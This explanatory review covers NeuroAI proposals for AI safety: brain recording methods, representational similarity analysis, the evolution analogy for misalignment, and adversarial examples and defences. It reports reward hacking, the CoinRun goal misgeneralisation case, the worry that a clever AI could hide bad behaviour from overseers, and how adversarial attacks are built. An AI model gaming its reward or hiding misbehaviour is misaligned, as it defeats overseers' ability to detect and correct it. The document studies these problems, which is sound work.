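# NeuroAI for AI safety: what brain science can contribute to robustness, specification and assurance

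## The three parts of AI safety and what neuroscience can supply

NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience and artificial intelligence to advance each other. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) applies the term both to studying brains for principles that could improve AI and to using AI as a tool for studying brains, and sometimes as a model of them. An early example is the convolutional network, long the standard design in machine vision. Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun based it on the hierarchy of stages that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had mapped in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight.

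NeuroAI for AI safety is the narrower and more recent idea that findings, data and methods from neuroscience can make AI systems safer, not just more capable. The main catalogue of proposals is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of more than a hundred pages by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024, revised April 2025). It starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. Because "safer" is too vague a goal to test a proposal against, the roadmap uses an existing division of AI safety into three parts.

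### Robustness, specification and assurance

Engineers can build aircraft with an extremely low chance of failure because fields such as control theory let them validate the design. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that machine learning comes with no such guarantees. Technical AI safety is the attempt to find the causes of unintended behaviour and make it rarer. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, introduced small test environments for problems such as reward gaming and safe exploration, and sorted the problems into robustness and specification. A year later, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues, also at DeepMind, added assurance as a third part.

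**Robustness** means behaving safely on unexpected, unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Zador and colleagues give the example of a medical image classifier that is trained at one hospital and performs worse at another, where the scanners, patients and imaging protocols differ. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution because they differ markedly from the training data. Hostile inputs include adversarial examples, which someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model misjudges them. Mineault and colleagues show a photograph of a chihuahua that a standard image-recognition network confidently labels "microwave" after a change too small for a person to notice. A robust system need not get everything right, and may instead fail gracefully or register that it is uncertain.

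**Specification** means getting a system to pursue what its designers intend, rather than a flawed statement of it. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, imagine a household robot that prepares meals. It cooks the family pet because it correctly infers that the pet is nutritious, and its designers have given it no notion of what the pet means to the family. The robot has no malice and reasons correctly, but its goal is flawed.

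Much of the work on specification uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number assigned to each outcome by a rule called the reward function. The value of a situation is the total reward the learner can expect from then on, so a strong position in chess has a high value even though only winning earns a reward. *Safe Machine Learning*, the programme of a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists "reward hacking" under specification. In reward hacking, the system exploits a gap between the reward its designers wrote down and the one they intended.

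**Assurance** means being able to check that a system works as intended, during both development and use. The drop in accuracy at the second hospital is a failure of robustness. If it goes unnoticed for a year because staff cannot see how the classifier reaches its answers and nobody compares those answers with later diagnoses, that is also a failure of assurance.

The boundaries between the three parts are partly conventional. ICLR lists fairness under specification, while Mineault and colleagues put detecting and correcting bias under assurance. The scheme works better for sorting research tasks than accidents, since one accident can easily involve all three parts.

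### Three levels at which to study a brain

A researcher who wants to borrow something from the brain has to decide how closely to study it. The usual guide is the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a brain solves (the computational level), the procedure and representations it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical machinery that carries the procedure out (the implementation level). For an owl hunting in the dark, the problem is to find where a sound comes from, the procedure is to compare the times at which the sound reaches each ear, and the implementation is the neurons and connections that make the comparison.

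Mineault and colleagues use the levels to show how their proposals differ. Inferring what the brain's learning optimises, building better models of human thought and training AI in a sequence patterned on evolution all belong to the computational level. Training AI on brain recordings and building networks that predict the responses of sensory neurons belong to the algorithmic level. A detailed simulation of a whole brain belongs to the implementation level, while simulated animals with virtual bodies span the algorithmic and implementation levels. Mineault and colleagues do not assign a level to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, presumably because its methods could serve at any level.

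Copying the brain at the lowest level requires little theory. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. They argue that this requires a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but no explanation of why any piece of cortex is organised as it is. Mineault and colleagues expect a solution at this level to be many years away and very inefficient to run. Working only at the higher levels takes less time and computing power, but researchers then have to guess which properties of the brain matter for safety, and a wrong guess leaves out the detail that made the brain robust. Mineault and colleagues recommend working at all the levels, which is sensible advice for a funder but does not help a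 single laboratory decide where to begin.

### What the instruments can and cannot resolve

The choice of level also depends on what researchers can measure. Electrodes in brain tissue record the electrical spikes of single neurons, with timing finer than a millisecond. Neuropixels probes, thin shafts that carry many recording sites, let researchers follow thousands of neurons across several brain areas at once, as Zador and colleagues report. That is still a tiny fraction of the about 86 billion neurons in a human brain, and Mineault and colleagues put the longest single session at three to four hours. Because the method requires surgery, recordings from inside human brains come mainly from patients, many with epilepsy.

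Calcium imaging records neural activity with a microscope instead of electrodes. Calcium rises inside a neuron when it fires, and researchers film a fluorescent indicator that brightens in response. They can see where each neuron lies and combine recordings from several days. In the worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish, they can record a large proportion of the nervous system's activity neuron by neuron. However, the fluorescence outlasts the spike, so rapid sequences blur together, and light cannot reach the deeper parts of a thick brain.

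Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole human brain without surgery. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by seconds, and each voxel, the smallest cube in the image, averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Mineault and colleagues note that, because of this averaging, a wide variety of models can account for the data equally well, so a good fit to fMRI is weak evidence that a model has captured what the neurons do. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to register changes within milliseconds, but the skull smears the signal, which makes it hard to tell where in the brain a change arose.

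A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Researchers usually make one by cutting preserved tissue into slices under 100 nanometres thick and imaging them with an electron microscope, because the features that identify a synapse measure only 20 to 30 nanometres. They have complete maps for *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and for the brain of the adult fruit fly, with about 130,000. Most connectomes don't record how strong the connections are, and Mineault and colleagues note that in some cases the strengths appear to matter more for what a circuit computes than which neurons are connected. Connectomes also don't include the rules by which connections change with learning.

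Neuroscience can also supply behavioural data, such as choices, judgements, eye movements and clicks on the part of a picture that revealed the answer. Researchers can collect these data online from thousands of people, often with less noise than brain recordings. But different processes can produce the same answer, and a system trained to reproduce human answers may do so by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

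Mineault and colleagues make the comparison roughly quantitative by collecting the rates at which experiments have decoded information from human brains. The highest rate for implanted electrodes is 13.3 bits per second, for decoding speech. One fMRI study of text decoding reached about 7. EEG reached 1.3 in a free spelling task and nearly 17 when flickering displays drove the brain's response, a method that is useful for typing but has little to do with how a person reasons. Overt behaviour reaches at most about 10 bits per second on the estimate they cite, and speech averages 39. The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the figures show that brain data do not automatically carry more information than asking people.

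By the same group's count, public archives hold around 100,000 hours of neural recordings and roughly 3.3 million neuron-hours from single neurons in animals (a neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour). The largest single-neuron datasets come mostly from zebrafish and mice. We may learn a good deal about robust vision from mice or macaques, but questions about trust or moral judgement need human subjects, and studies of healthy humans usually rely on coarse instruments.

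### Comparing a brain with a network

Researchers with recordings from a brain can test whether an AI system handles the same pictures in a similar way by comparing representations. A representation is the pattern of activity by which a brain or network encodes an input, such as a list of three firing rates for three recorded neurons or a list of unit activations for a neural network. The two lists cannot be compared entry by entry, because the neurons have no predefined match among the units and the lists usually differ in length. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances instead. Researchers measure how far apart the patterns for each pair of inputs are within each system, then check whether the two sets of distances agree.

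In an invented example, a picture of a dog evokes 10, 8 and 2 spikes per second in three neurons, a wolf 9, 9 and 3, and a car 2, 1 and 9. Adding up the differences neuron by neuron gives a distance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 between dog and wolf, and 8 + 7 + 7 = 22 between dog and car. Network A has two units, with activations of 0.9 and 0.2 for the dog, 0.8 and 0.3 for the wolf, and 0.1 and 0.9 for the car. Network B has learned to rely on the background, which is snow for the wolf and a street for the dog and the car. Its activations are 0.2 and 0.9 for the dog, 0.9 and 0.1 for the wolf, and 0.3 and 0.8 for the car.

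| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Dog and car | 22 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Wolf and car | 21 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Only the pattern down each column matters, not the absolute sizes. The brain's column correlates at 0.995 with network A's and at −0.65 with network B's.

Three pictures prove very little, because a network that could only tell fur from metal would score about as well as network A. Larger picture sets make the test harder to pass by luck (a thousand pictures yield 499,500 pairs), but a high score still shows only that two systems group inputs alike, possibly through different computations.

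RSA can also serve as a training signal. In simulations by Mineault and colleagues, a "student" network learned both to give the right labels and to reproduce the similarities among a "teacher" network's internal representations. In real applications, researchers use brain recordings instead of a teacher network.

### From emulation to eight proposals

The idea of copying brains did not begin with AI safety. Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, and its introduction lists reasons for interest in emulation that do not include safer AI: a test bed for neuroscience, the economic effects of copyable minds, back-up copies of individuals, and puzzles about mind and identity.

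Sarma and Hay did make safety their purpose. They took up the idea that an AI system should infer human values by observing people, and pointed out that such a system must start with a rough assumption about what those values are like. With a better assumption, it could learn from fewer examples and do less harm while learning. They suggested basing the assumption on the emotional systems that humans share with other mammals, and treating the rest of human values as the product of human cognition and several millennia of culture. The same group returned to the argument in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), where they acknowledged major controversies in the fields they drew on. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) combined the argument with a second programme, the simulation of simple animals such as worms, flies and zebrafish.

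When Mineault and colleagues began cataloguing the proposals, they found many still "in embryonic form", scattered across white papers, blog posts and short talks. For each, they described the idea, assessed its feasibility and which risk it would reduce, and made recommendations. They favoured approaches that would improve safety without greatly increasing AI capabilities. The first version of the roadmap, from November 2024, listed seven proposals, and the revision added the evolutionary curriculum.

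The roadmap labels three of the eight "simulation". The idea is that a sufficiently faithful model of a human mind would also have that mind's safety-relevant properties, and so would bear on robustness, specification and assurance together. In the table, "loss function" means the rule that scores errors during learning, which is closely related to the reward function.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Part of safety |
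|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Train networks to predict how recorded neurons respond to any stimulus ("sensory digital twins"), find out what makes them robust, and build that into AI | Robustness |
| Build embodied digital twins | Train models on brain activity and behaviour, then run them in virtual bodies and surroundings | All three, through simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate brains in detail from connectomes and recordings of activity | All three, through simulation |
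| Develop better cognitive architectures | Scale up models that treat human thought as reasoning with probabilities | All three, through simulation, and assurance in particular |
| Use brain data to fine-tune AI | Train existing AI systems further on brain data, so that their representations come closer to human ones | Specification and robustness |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Take AI systems through a training sequence modelled on natural evolution | Specification |
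| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out from brain data and behaviour which loss and reward functions guide the brain's learning | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Apply the methods of brain research to the inner workings of AI systems | Assurance |

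## Why the brain might be a model for safe general intelligence

A researcher can borrow tools and data from neuroscience without believing that the brain is a good model of a safe mind. Mineault and colleagues do believe it. They write of a "natural alignment" among human beings, by which they mean that evolution has shaped the brain so that people can learn from a society and take part in it, and they recommend that AI researchers study its biological basis. Their argument rests on four premises:

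1. Humans have properties that a safe AI system would need. They perceive well in unfamiliar conditions, explore without much harm, grasp what other people mean, and cooperate.
2. These properties come from the brain's architecture and learning rules.
3. Researchers can separate them from the brain's less welcome properties.
4. Engineers can transfer them to machines, where they will still work.

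The premises are easiest to defend for perception. Mammals, birds and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) all cope flexibly with unfamiliar surroundings, so researchers have several kinds of brain to compare. Engineers can also test whether a network has acquired robust sight by showing it altered pictures, though people misjudge some of those pictures too. The premises are harder to defend for cooperation, which often fails and, unlike robust sight, depends on upbringing and laws as well as brains. No comparable set of tests can show that a machine has learned to cooperate. Most of the dispute is therefore about cooperation, and about human values more generally.

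### Humans as evidence about how values form

The best reason to study people is that they are the only available evidence of how a learning process produces values in a general intelligence. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), made this case in 2022 with the example of diamonds. Alignment researchers had asked how to build a machine that cares about diamonds, as a simplified version of building one that cares about human welfare. They studied the problem using idealised mathematical agents, without knowing whether it had a neat solution. But many people do care about diamonds, and their genes and experience caused them to, even if nobody has worked out how. The same is true of people who love their children, or who give up meat for the sake of animals that can do nothing for them in return. Turner and Pope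 therefore wanted researchers to start by studying people.

They also expected the first general AI to acquire its values in a way much closer to how a person learns over a lifetime than to how an idealised agent works. This was an uncertain prediction about engineering, but a reasonable one, since today's systems learn their behaviour from large amounts of data and nobody writes out their goals in advance. An early critic compared the argument to saying that nuclear forces hold a lot of untapped energy, which is true but of little use until somebody finds a way to tap it.

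Defenders of the argument find the variation in human kindness encouraging. Choosing the kindest of 1,000 people amounts to only about ten yes-or-no choices (2¹⁰ is 1,024), and that person will already treat others far better than the average person does. Defenders also reason that people would hardly differ if human kindness had reached its ceiling, so whatever produces it probably has room to grow. This inference is shaky, because variation among people doesn't show that a trait can extend far beyond the human range. People differ in height, for example, but that doesn't mean a ten-metre person could stand up. Selection must also rely on visible conduct, so it will favour people who are good at appearing kind.

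*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too, and if humans can't, the outlook is bleak whatever anyone builds. The essay concedes that such systems would need good social motives and that nobody yet knows how to program them. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* adds that safety plans which keep trusted people in charge of AI already rely on human trustworthiness without explaining it, and urges researchers to find the explanation. A fair objection in the discussion of that proposal is that children and chimpanzees also have social instincts, but these fall far short of the judgement needed to oversee AI systems, and nobody suggests giving them that job.

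### The evolution analogy

Human evolution is also the best-known example of a training process that went wrong. Natural selection favours genes with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning genes that leave more copies of themselves. But people do not pursue this fitness. They eat sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and they use contraception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build on this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their story, as *IABIED Book Review* summarises it, two aliens try to predict what humans will want. One expects them to care only about fitness, and so to eat only for nourishment and have sex only for offspring. The other correctly predicts that humans will have drives that merely correlated with fitness in the past, and will keep them even after learning what fitness is. By analogy, an AI system rewarded for helping people could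 end up caring about something that only accompanied helping during training.

In 2022, researchers trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. During training, going to the coin and going to the end had earned exactly the same reward, so the reward did not favour the intended goal.

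Humans can be both the model of natural alignment and the standard example of misalignment because the two claims use different standards. Mineault and colleagues compare people with what their society expects of them, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare people with what natural selection favors. But the comparison with evolution casts doubt on the step from brains to machines. An engineer who copied the brain's reward signals into an AI system would be giving crude signals to a powerful learner, much as evolution did, and would not know which values would develop from them.

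*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives the most detailed reply. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working.) Pope points out that evolution adjusts the genome, which sets up a learner, and the learner then acquires its values during its own life. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Nearly everything the brain has learned is lost at death, apart from what culture passes on. AI developers instead train one large network directly and keep it.

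Pope therefore considers contraception a poor example of a trained system misbehaving in a new environment. Each modern person learns their values afresh from different experiences, so comparing ancient and modern humans means comparing two training runs rather than one trained system in two environments. He thinks learning within a lifetime is the better parallel for AI training. If he is right, his reply strengthens the case for neuroscience, because neuroscientists study that kind of learning. But it doesn't address CoinRun, where the wrong goal arose in ordinary training with no evolution involved.

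*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to dog breeding. Gradient descent adjusts a network's connections in small steps to improve its score on tasks that people choose, much as breeders choose which dogs to keep. Dogs adapted to the surroundings people made for them, so it would be strange to fault them for not maximising their fitness everywhere. It is more useful to ask how friendly breeding made them. This comparison is more hopeful, but it may not hold for an AI system clever enough to hide bad behaviour, since breeders could see which dogs bit.

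*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts reproductive success as the test of whether evolution aligned humans, and argues that humans pass it because their intelligence has enormously increased their numbers. The essay adds that if intelligent species regularly lost interest in reproduction, the fossil record should hold traces of earlier civilisations that died out. But only one species has ever reached this level of technology, and it has had reliable contraception for only a few generations. Birth rates are now below replacement in many countries, so it is too early to tell whether humans' reproductive success will last.

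A speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* argues that the lesson from evolution holds even though gradient descent differs from natural selection. Fitness is not among human motives, and the link between parental love and fitness has weakened as industrial society has given parents more options. A more capable mind has still more options, so its goals can diverge further from what it was trained for. This seems right as a warning, but the analogy is little use for estimating how often AI training will fail. Evolution had no designer to check the results and try again with better examples, whereas the designers of CoinRun could have moved the coin during training.

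### What institutions and equal power contribute

The case for studying brains to make AI safe assumes that good human conduct comes from the brain. In their abstract, Mineault and colleagues attribute the safety-relevant properties to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms without qualification, but in their introduction they write that cooperation emerges from that architecture only "in part". The size of that part matters because copying a brain would not reproduce the society that may account for the rest.

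Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate tasks to people. A bookkeeper may be honest by temperament, but she also works under auditors and courts, her colleagues would notice missing money, and she will one day need a reference. AI systems operate without those constraints, and they act faster, on a larger scale and more opaquely than any employee.

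Pope's account of culture makes this objection harder to dismiss. He stresses that evolution barely changed the human brain while culture transformed what humans could do. The same observation applies to behaviour. If people in societies that practised slavery and people in societies that abolished it had much the same brains, the brain alone cannot explain the difference.

Differences in power also complicate the case for using the brain as a model for safe AI. Most people live among others who are about as strong as they are, and they treat much weaker creatures, such as farm animals, far worse. Even strong people have a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak, because illness or bad luck could make them weak too. People who accept such rules may then extend them to others who were never powerful. An AI system that could copy itself and never expected to need protection would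 lack that selfish reason to support the rules.

Parents hold almost total power over an infant, and most of them care for it. Some people also campaign for animals that will never repay them. So kindness does not always require equality or mutual dependence, and Turner and Pope want researchers to find out what produces it in these cases before concluding that it cannot be reproduced. They regard the inference from farm animals to AI as only an analogy until somebody describes the mechanism. That is fair, but the inference from loving parents to a loving machine is also an analogy, and parents mostly care for their own children.

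The evidence from twins, like the evidence from institutions, suggests that good conduct depends on more than the brain's design. Mineault and colleagues themselves mention that people with identical genes can lead very different lives. A copy of the brain's architecture and learning rules would still need something to learn from, and its character would depend on what that was. The evolutionary and institutional explanations of good conduct are also compatible. If evolution prepared the brain to learn a society's norms, as Mineault and colleagues hold, then the brain works as intended only where there are norms to learn and people who enforce them. Engineers who copied the brain's way of learning would have to supply both, through audits, limits on what any one system may do, and other parties with the power to object.

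### War, bias and selective copying

Humans also wage war, favour their own group, and judge by shortcuts that leave them open to manipulation. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these faults along with its strengths. Copying an admirable person does not solve the problem. Even a copy of Gandhi, their example, would raise hard questions about identity and values, and it might not behave like him if it got some physical detail wrong or lived a different life. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad raise a related doubt about any plan to align AI with human preferences, since sociopaths and sadists have preferences too.

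Mineault and colleagues propose reproducing only particular beneficial properties of the brain, such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). They expect this to be easiest at the computational and algorithmic levels, where researchers can choose what to leave out.

This answer fits badly with the roadmap's simulation proposals. Emulating a whole brain is attractive because it requires little theory, but without a theory of the brain, researchers cannot tell which parts to omit. Mineault and colleagues hope that interpretability methods might one day let researchers steer a detailed brain model away from its faults, though they admit this is speculative.

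Building AI without imitating the brain would not guarantee an unselfish machine either. *The Selfish Machine* examines Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that natural selection can act on any group of things that vary, pass on their traits, and spread more or less successfully because of those traits. Competing AI products may meet all three conditions. If so, market pressure could favour self-serving systems.

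### Separating cooperation from favouritism

Copying the brain's good traits without its flaws may be difficult. Mineault and colleagues count cooperation among the features worth copying and preference for one's own group among the flaws, but both may come from the same brain mechanisms.

Suppose a woman in an experiment will pay up to 8 dollars to benefit a member of her group and up to 2 dollars to benefit an outsider. Two explanations fit her choices perfectly. The first is that she has a general concern for others, worth 8 dollars, and a separate bias that subtracts 6 for outsiders. The second is that her brain judges how close the other person is to her, and this judgement produces her concern, which is worth 8 dollars for a close person and 2 for a distant one.

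The explanations differ in what would happen if researchers could intervene. Silencing the separate bias would lead her to pay up to 8 dollars for anybody, whereas silencing the judgement of closeness would lead her to pay nothing for anybody, because her concern would have lost its source. An engineer who trained a network to imitate her choices would not know which mechanism it had learned, and adding recordings of her brain would help only if the two mechanisms looked different in the recordings. Researchers can silence chosen groups of neurons in animals but rarely in people. In the network, they can do this freely and check whether its concern for insiders remains.

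If concern and closeness do share a mechanism, the engineer could still overwrite the judgement of closeness with a fixed value. Whether that value should be 8, 5 or 2 is a moral choice that we cannot settle by studying the woman's brain. The most generous setting is not clearly the safest, since a system that pays 8 dollars for every stranger is easy to exploit. The woman may favour insiders partly because they have returned favours in the past. Experimenters could test this by pairing her with reliable and unreliable members of both groups. If reliability explained most of her choices, the engineer could make the system's cooperation depend on a partner's record instead of their group.

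If human group loyalty depends on closeness itself, copying it into an AI system could make matters worse than they are in humans. On most measures, AI systems are more similar to each other than to people, so a machine with a faithful copy of this trait might favor other AI systems and treat people as outsiders.

### Aircraft without feathers

Engineers may also not need the brain's solution, even when they understand it. Aircraft have no feathers and do not flap, and sceptics conclude that safe AI need not resemble a brain. Defenders of brain research point instead to the Wright brothers. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds roll by changing the angle of their wing tips, and the brothers then found a way to twist the wings of their own machine, although there is some dispute about how much they learned from birds. Defenders add that no bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamic principles behind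 bird flight also work for aircraft that lift far more. By the same reasoning, a machine that works on the principles behind human kindness could be kinder than humans are.

The comparison with the Wrights overstates how easily neuroscience can guide AI safety. The Wrights could see within seconds whether a design flew, and engineers developed a theory of lift that holds for any wing. There is no comparable theory of cooperation, so nobody can say with confidence which features of the brain are essential to it and which are incidental. Tests of cooperation are also slower and less reliable, since a system may cooperate for years only because it has had no opportunity to gain by doing otherwise.

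*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether a safe machine's motives have to resemble ours. It accepts that alien motives are dangerous in a system that pursues long-term outcomes as far as it can, but argues that human-like motives with even small flaws would be dangerous there too. It proposes building a different kind of system instead, and considers alien motives less of a worry in systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. If that is correct, a machine might be safe because it reliably stays within its instructions, whether or not it has anything like human sympathy. Neuroscience would then be a possible but not essential source of ideas about safe motives.

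### What brain data could add to human text

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, complicate the case in another way, because they already learn from human behaviour. Developers train them on vast amounts of writing, including promises, apologies, court judgments and quarrels about fairness, and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. The models have become good at working out what people mean without brain recordings, so anyone who proposes to collect brain data has to explain what it would add. They have also absorbed human prejudices from the same writing, so the problem of selective copying arises here as well.

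Brain recordings might contain information about how a person reached an answer. Someone who helps out of concern and someone who helps in order to look good may write the same friendly message. If their brains differ in a way that instruments can detect, a model trained on recordings could in principle learn to tell the two apart, which it could not do from the text alone. This is only a hope for now because current instruments are limited, especially for detecting something as subtle as a motive.

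Another candidate is knowledge that people seldom write down. In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) note that a language model can write "This avocado is soft" but has never pressed an avocado and felt it give. They argue that the brain ties perception closely to action. In mice, activity across almost the whole cortex changes just before the animal moves, and regions that control movement send copies of their commands to other regions, which can then predict what the animal will sense. On their account, this experience of acting and observing the result lets people reject imagined events that break the laws of physics, and a model without it is more likely to state falsehoods with confidence.

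Rao and colleagues mostly want to borrow a design from the brain. They would split an AI system into a part that predicts what will happen and a part that chooses actions, arrange both in layers from the detailed to the abstract, and add an episodic memory, which stores particular events. They expect this system to be easier to interpret and less likely to make things up. Some of their support comes from puzzles that language models failed at the time. Those failures are weak evidence for a permanent gap, since later models have often solved such puzzles without any redesign. The argument from interpretability does not depend on those failures, but testing it would require building the system.

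Voudouris and colleagues would apply the sciences of the mind to the people who supervise AI. People select the training data, rate the answers and check the finished systems, so any weakness in their judgement affects the result. The paper lists bias, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and trouble checking work beyond one's own expertise. Research on these weaknesses could make AI safer by improving human supervision, without treating the brain as a blueprint. Much of it would rely on behavioural experiments, which cost far less than brain recordings.

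Brain recordings have to improve a model more than a cheaper alternative, such as collecting extra judgements from the same people. Comparing a model trained on recordings with an untouched one would not test this. Researchers would need to train one copy of a model on recordings and another on extra judgements that cost the same to collect, then test both on unfamiliar tasks. A third copy, trained on recordings shuffled so that they no longer matched the pictures or sentences, would show how much of any gain came from the extra training alone.

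## Making perception robust with recordings from visual cortex

Mineault and colleagues want to make machine vision more robust with sensory digital twins, which are networks that predict how recorded neurons respond to any stimulus. Neuroscientists have become good at predicting these responses. There is much less evidence that using the twins makes image classifiers safer, mainly because most experiments compared a brain-trained network with one that had no defence.

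### How a tiny change fools a classifier

The chihuahua image that a network labelled "microwave" is an adversarial example. To make one, an attacker works out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would push the network towards a wrong answer, then nudges every pixel that way. Each nudge has almost no effect on its own, but the effects add up over the picture's many pixels.

Suppose a network adds up evidence and answers "dog" whenever the total is above zero. In one picture, the shape of the head contributes 5 points and a faint texture spread over 10,000 pixels contributes another 3. Changing the brightness of any one of those pixels by one step, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, moves the total by 0.001. An attacker who shifts all of them by one step in the direction that lowers the total can therefore reduce it by 10 points, from 8 to −2. The shape of the head stays the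 same, and nobody looking at the picture would notice the difference.

Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues drew a general distinction between robust and non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A robust feature, like the shape of the head, still predicts the right label after small changes to the picture. A non-robust feature, like the texture, predicts the label equally well on ordinary pictures but not after small changes. Mineault and colleagues add that non-robust features far outnumber robust ones, and that ordinary training only improves accuracy on ordinary pictures, so nothing discourages a network from using non-robust features.

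On this account, a fooled network has learned a real pattern in its training pictures that people don't see. The altered picture counts as adversarial only because a person sees no change in it, so brain recordings might help. If evolution has led animals to rely on robust features, their neurons should respond to those features and not to most others.

Researchers have found similar weaknesses outside image recognition, in language models and in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Attackers do not always need access to a network's internals, because they can gradually adjust an input while watching how the network's answers change.

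The standard defence is adversarial training. Throughout training, developers attack their own network with altered pictures, then train it on those pictures with the correct labels. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), alters a picture in several small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error. After each step, any pixel that has changed by more than a set limit, ε, is brought back to that limit. With an ε of 4/255, no pixel can change by more than four levels on the 0–255 brightness scale.

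Adversarial training helps a lot, but networks trained this way still make many more mistakes under attack than on ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four networks with high accuracy under attack. All were adversarially trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best network labelled 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with the same limit of four steps. The weakest fell from 71.0% to 42.2%.

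More computing power narrows the gap slowly. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues studied how the defence improves with scale on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Mineault and colleagues report that the best-defended networks had needed about as much computing as the language model GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people. Reaching human level on ImageNet would have taken several orders of magnitude more computing than GPT-4. These projections assumed the training methods of 2024, so they show how inefficient the defence was then rather than a permanent limit.

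### From a picture to a predicted firing rate

Most sensory digital twins model the primary visual cortex, or V1, where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes. Researchers show an animal thousands of pictures while they record from thousands of its neurons, and then train a network that works in four steps:

1. The network receives the picture as a grid of pixel values, sometimes along with the animal's eye position and pupil size.
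2. A shared **core**, usually a convolutional network, turns the pixels into a set of features, such as how strongly each part of the picture contains a vertical edge.
3. A **readout**, which belongs to one neuron, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.
4. The total gives the neuron's predicted firing rate, which the researchers compare with the recorded one.

For example, a neuron's readout might have a weight of 2 for vertical edges and 0.5 for horizontal edges at one spot. If the core assigns these features values of 6 and 4, the twin predicts 2 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 14 spikes per second. If the neuron actually fired at 10 spikes per second, training adjusts the weights in both the readout and the core to reduce the error.

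The core contains what the neurons of an area have in common, so researchers can train it on many animals and then fit only new readouts for each new animal. AI developers would also want the core, because it represents how the area processes pictures in general. Once the twin works, researchers can show it far more pictures than they could show any animal. They can also examine its internals directly, as with any artificial network.

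Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a large twin of this kind for mice. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice watching videos, and trained a core on eight of those mice, with about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes of video. Their network also had one module that corrected for where the mouse was looking and another that tracked its running and pupil size. Removing either module lowered accuracy by less than 3%, a far smaller effect than that of dataset size.

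They then froze the core and fitted the rest of the network to new mice. To reach a set level of accuracy on natural videos, a twin with the ready-made core needed less than 30 minutes of recording from a new mouse, while a twin trained on that mouse alone needed over an hour. The team also tested drifting striped patches, which the core had never encountered. Here, 16 minutes of recording did the work of more than an hour. (Mineault and colleagues give the longer time as 76 minutes, the most training data that any twin in the comparison received.)

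The success on unfamiliar stimuli matters more for safety than the time saved, but the test was fairly undemanding. Striped patches and moving dots are unlike natural video, but nobody designed them to make the twin fail.

### How much recording a good twin needs

Bruno Olshausen and David Field once estimated that neuroscientists did not know what 85% of V1 was doing, although it is among the most studied parts of the brain. Mineault and colleagues wanted to know how much recording would close that gap. They measured progress by explained variance, the share of the variation in a neuron's responses that a digital twin predicts. They excluded variation between repeated showings of the same picture, because it can't be predicted from the picture.

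Across ten studies, the explained variance followed a simple law:

explained variance = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*)

Here *t* is the recording time, *a* sets how quickly more recording helps, and *c* sets how easy the neurons are to predict. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, following an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears 1.

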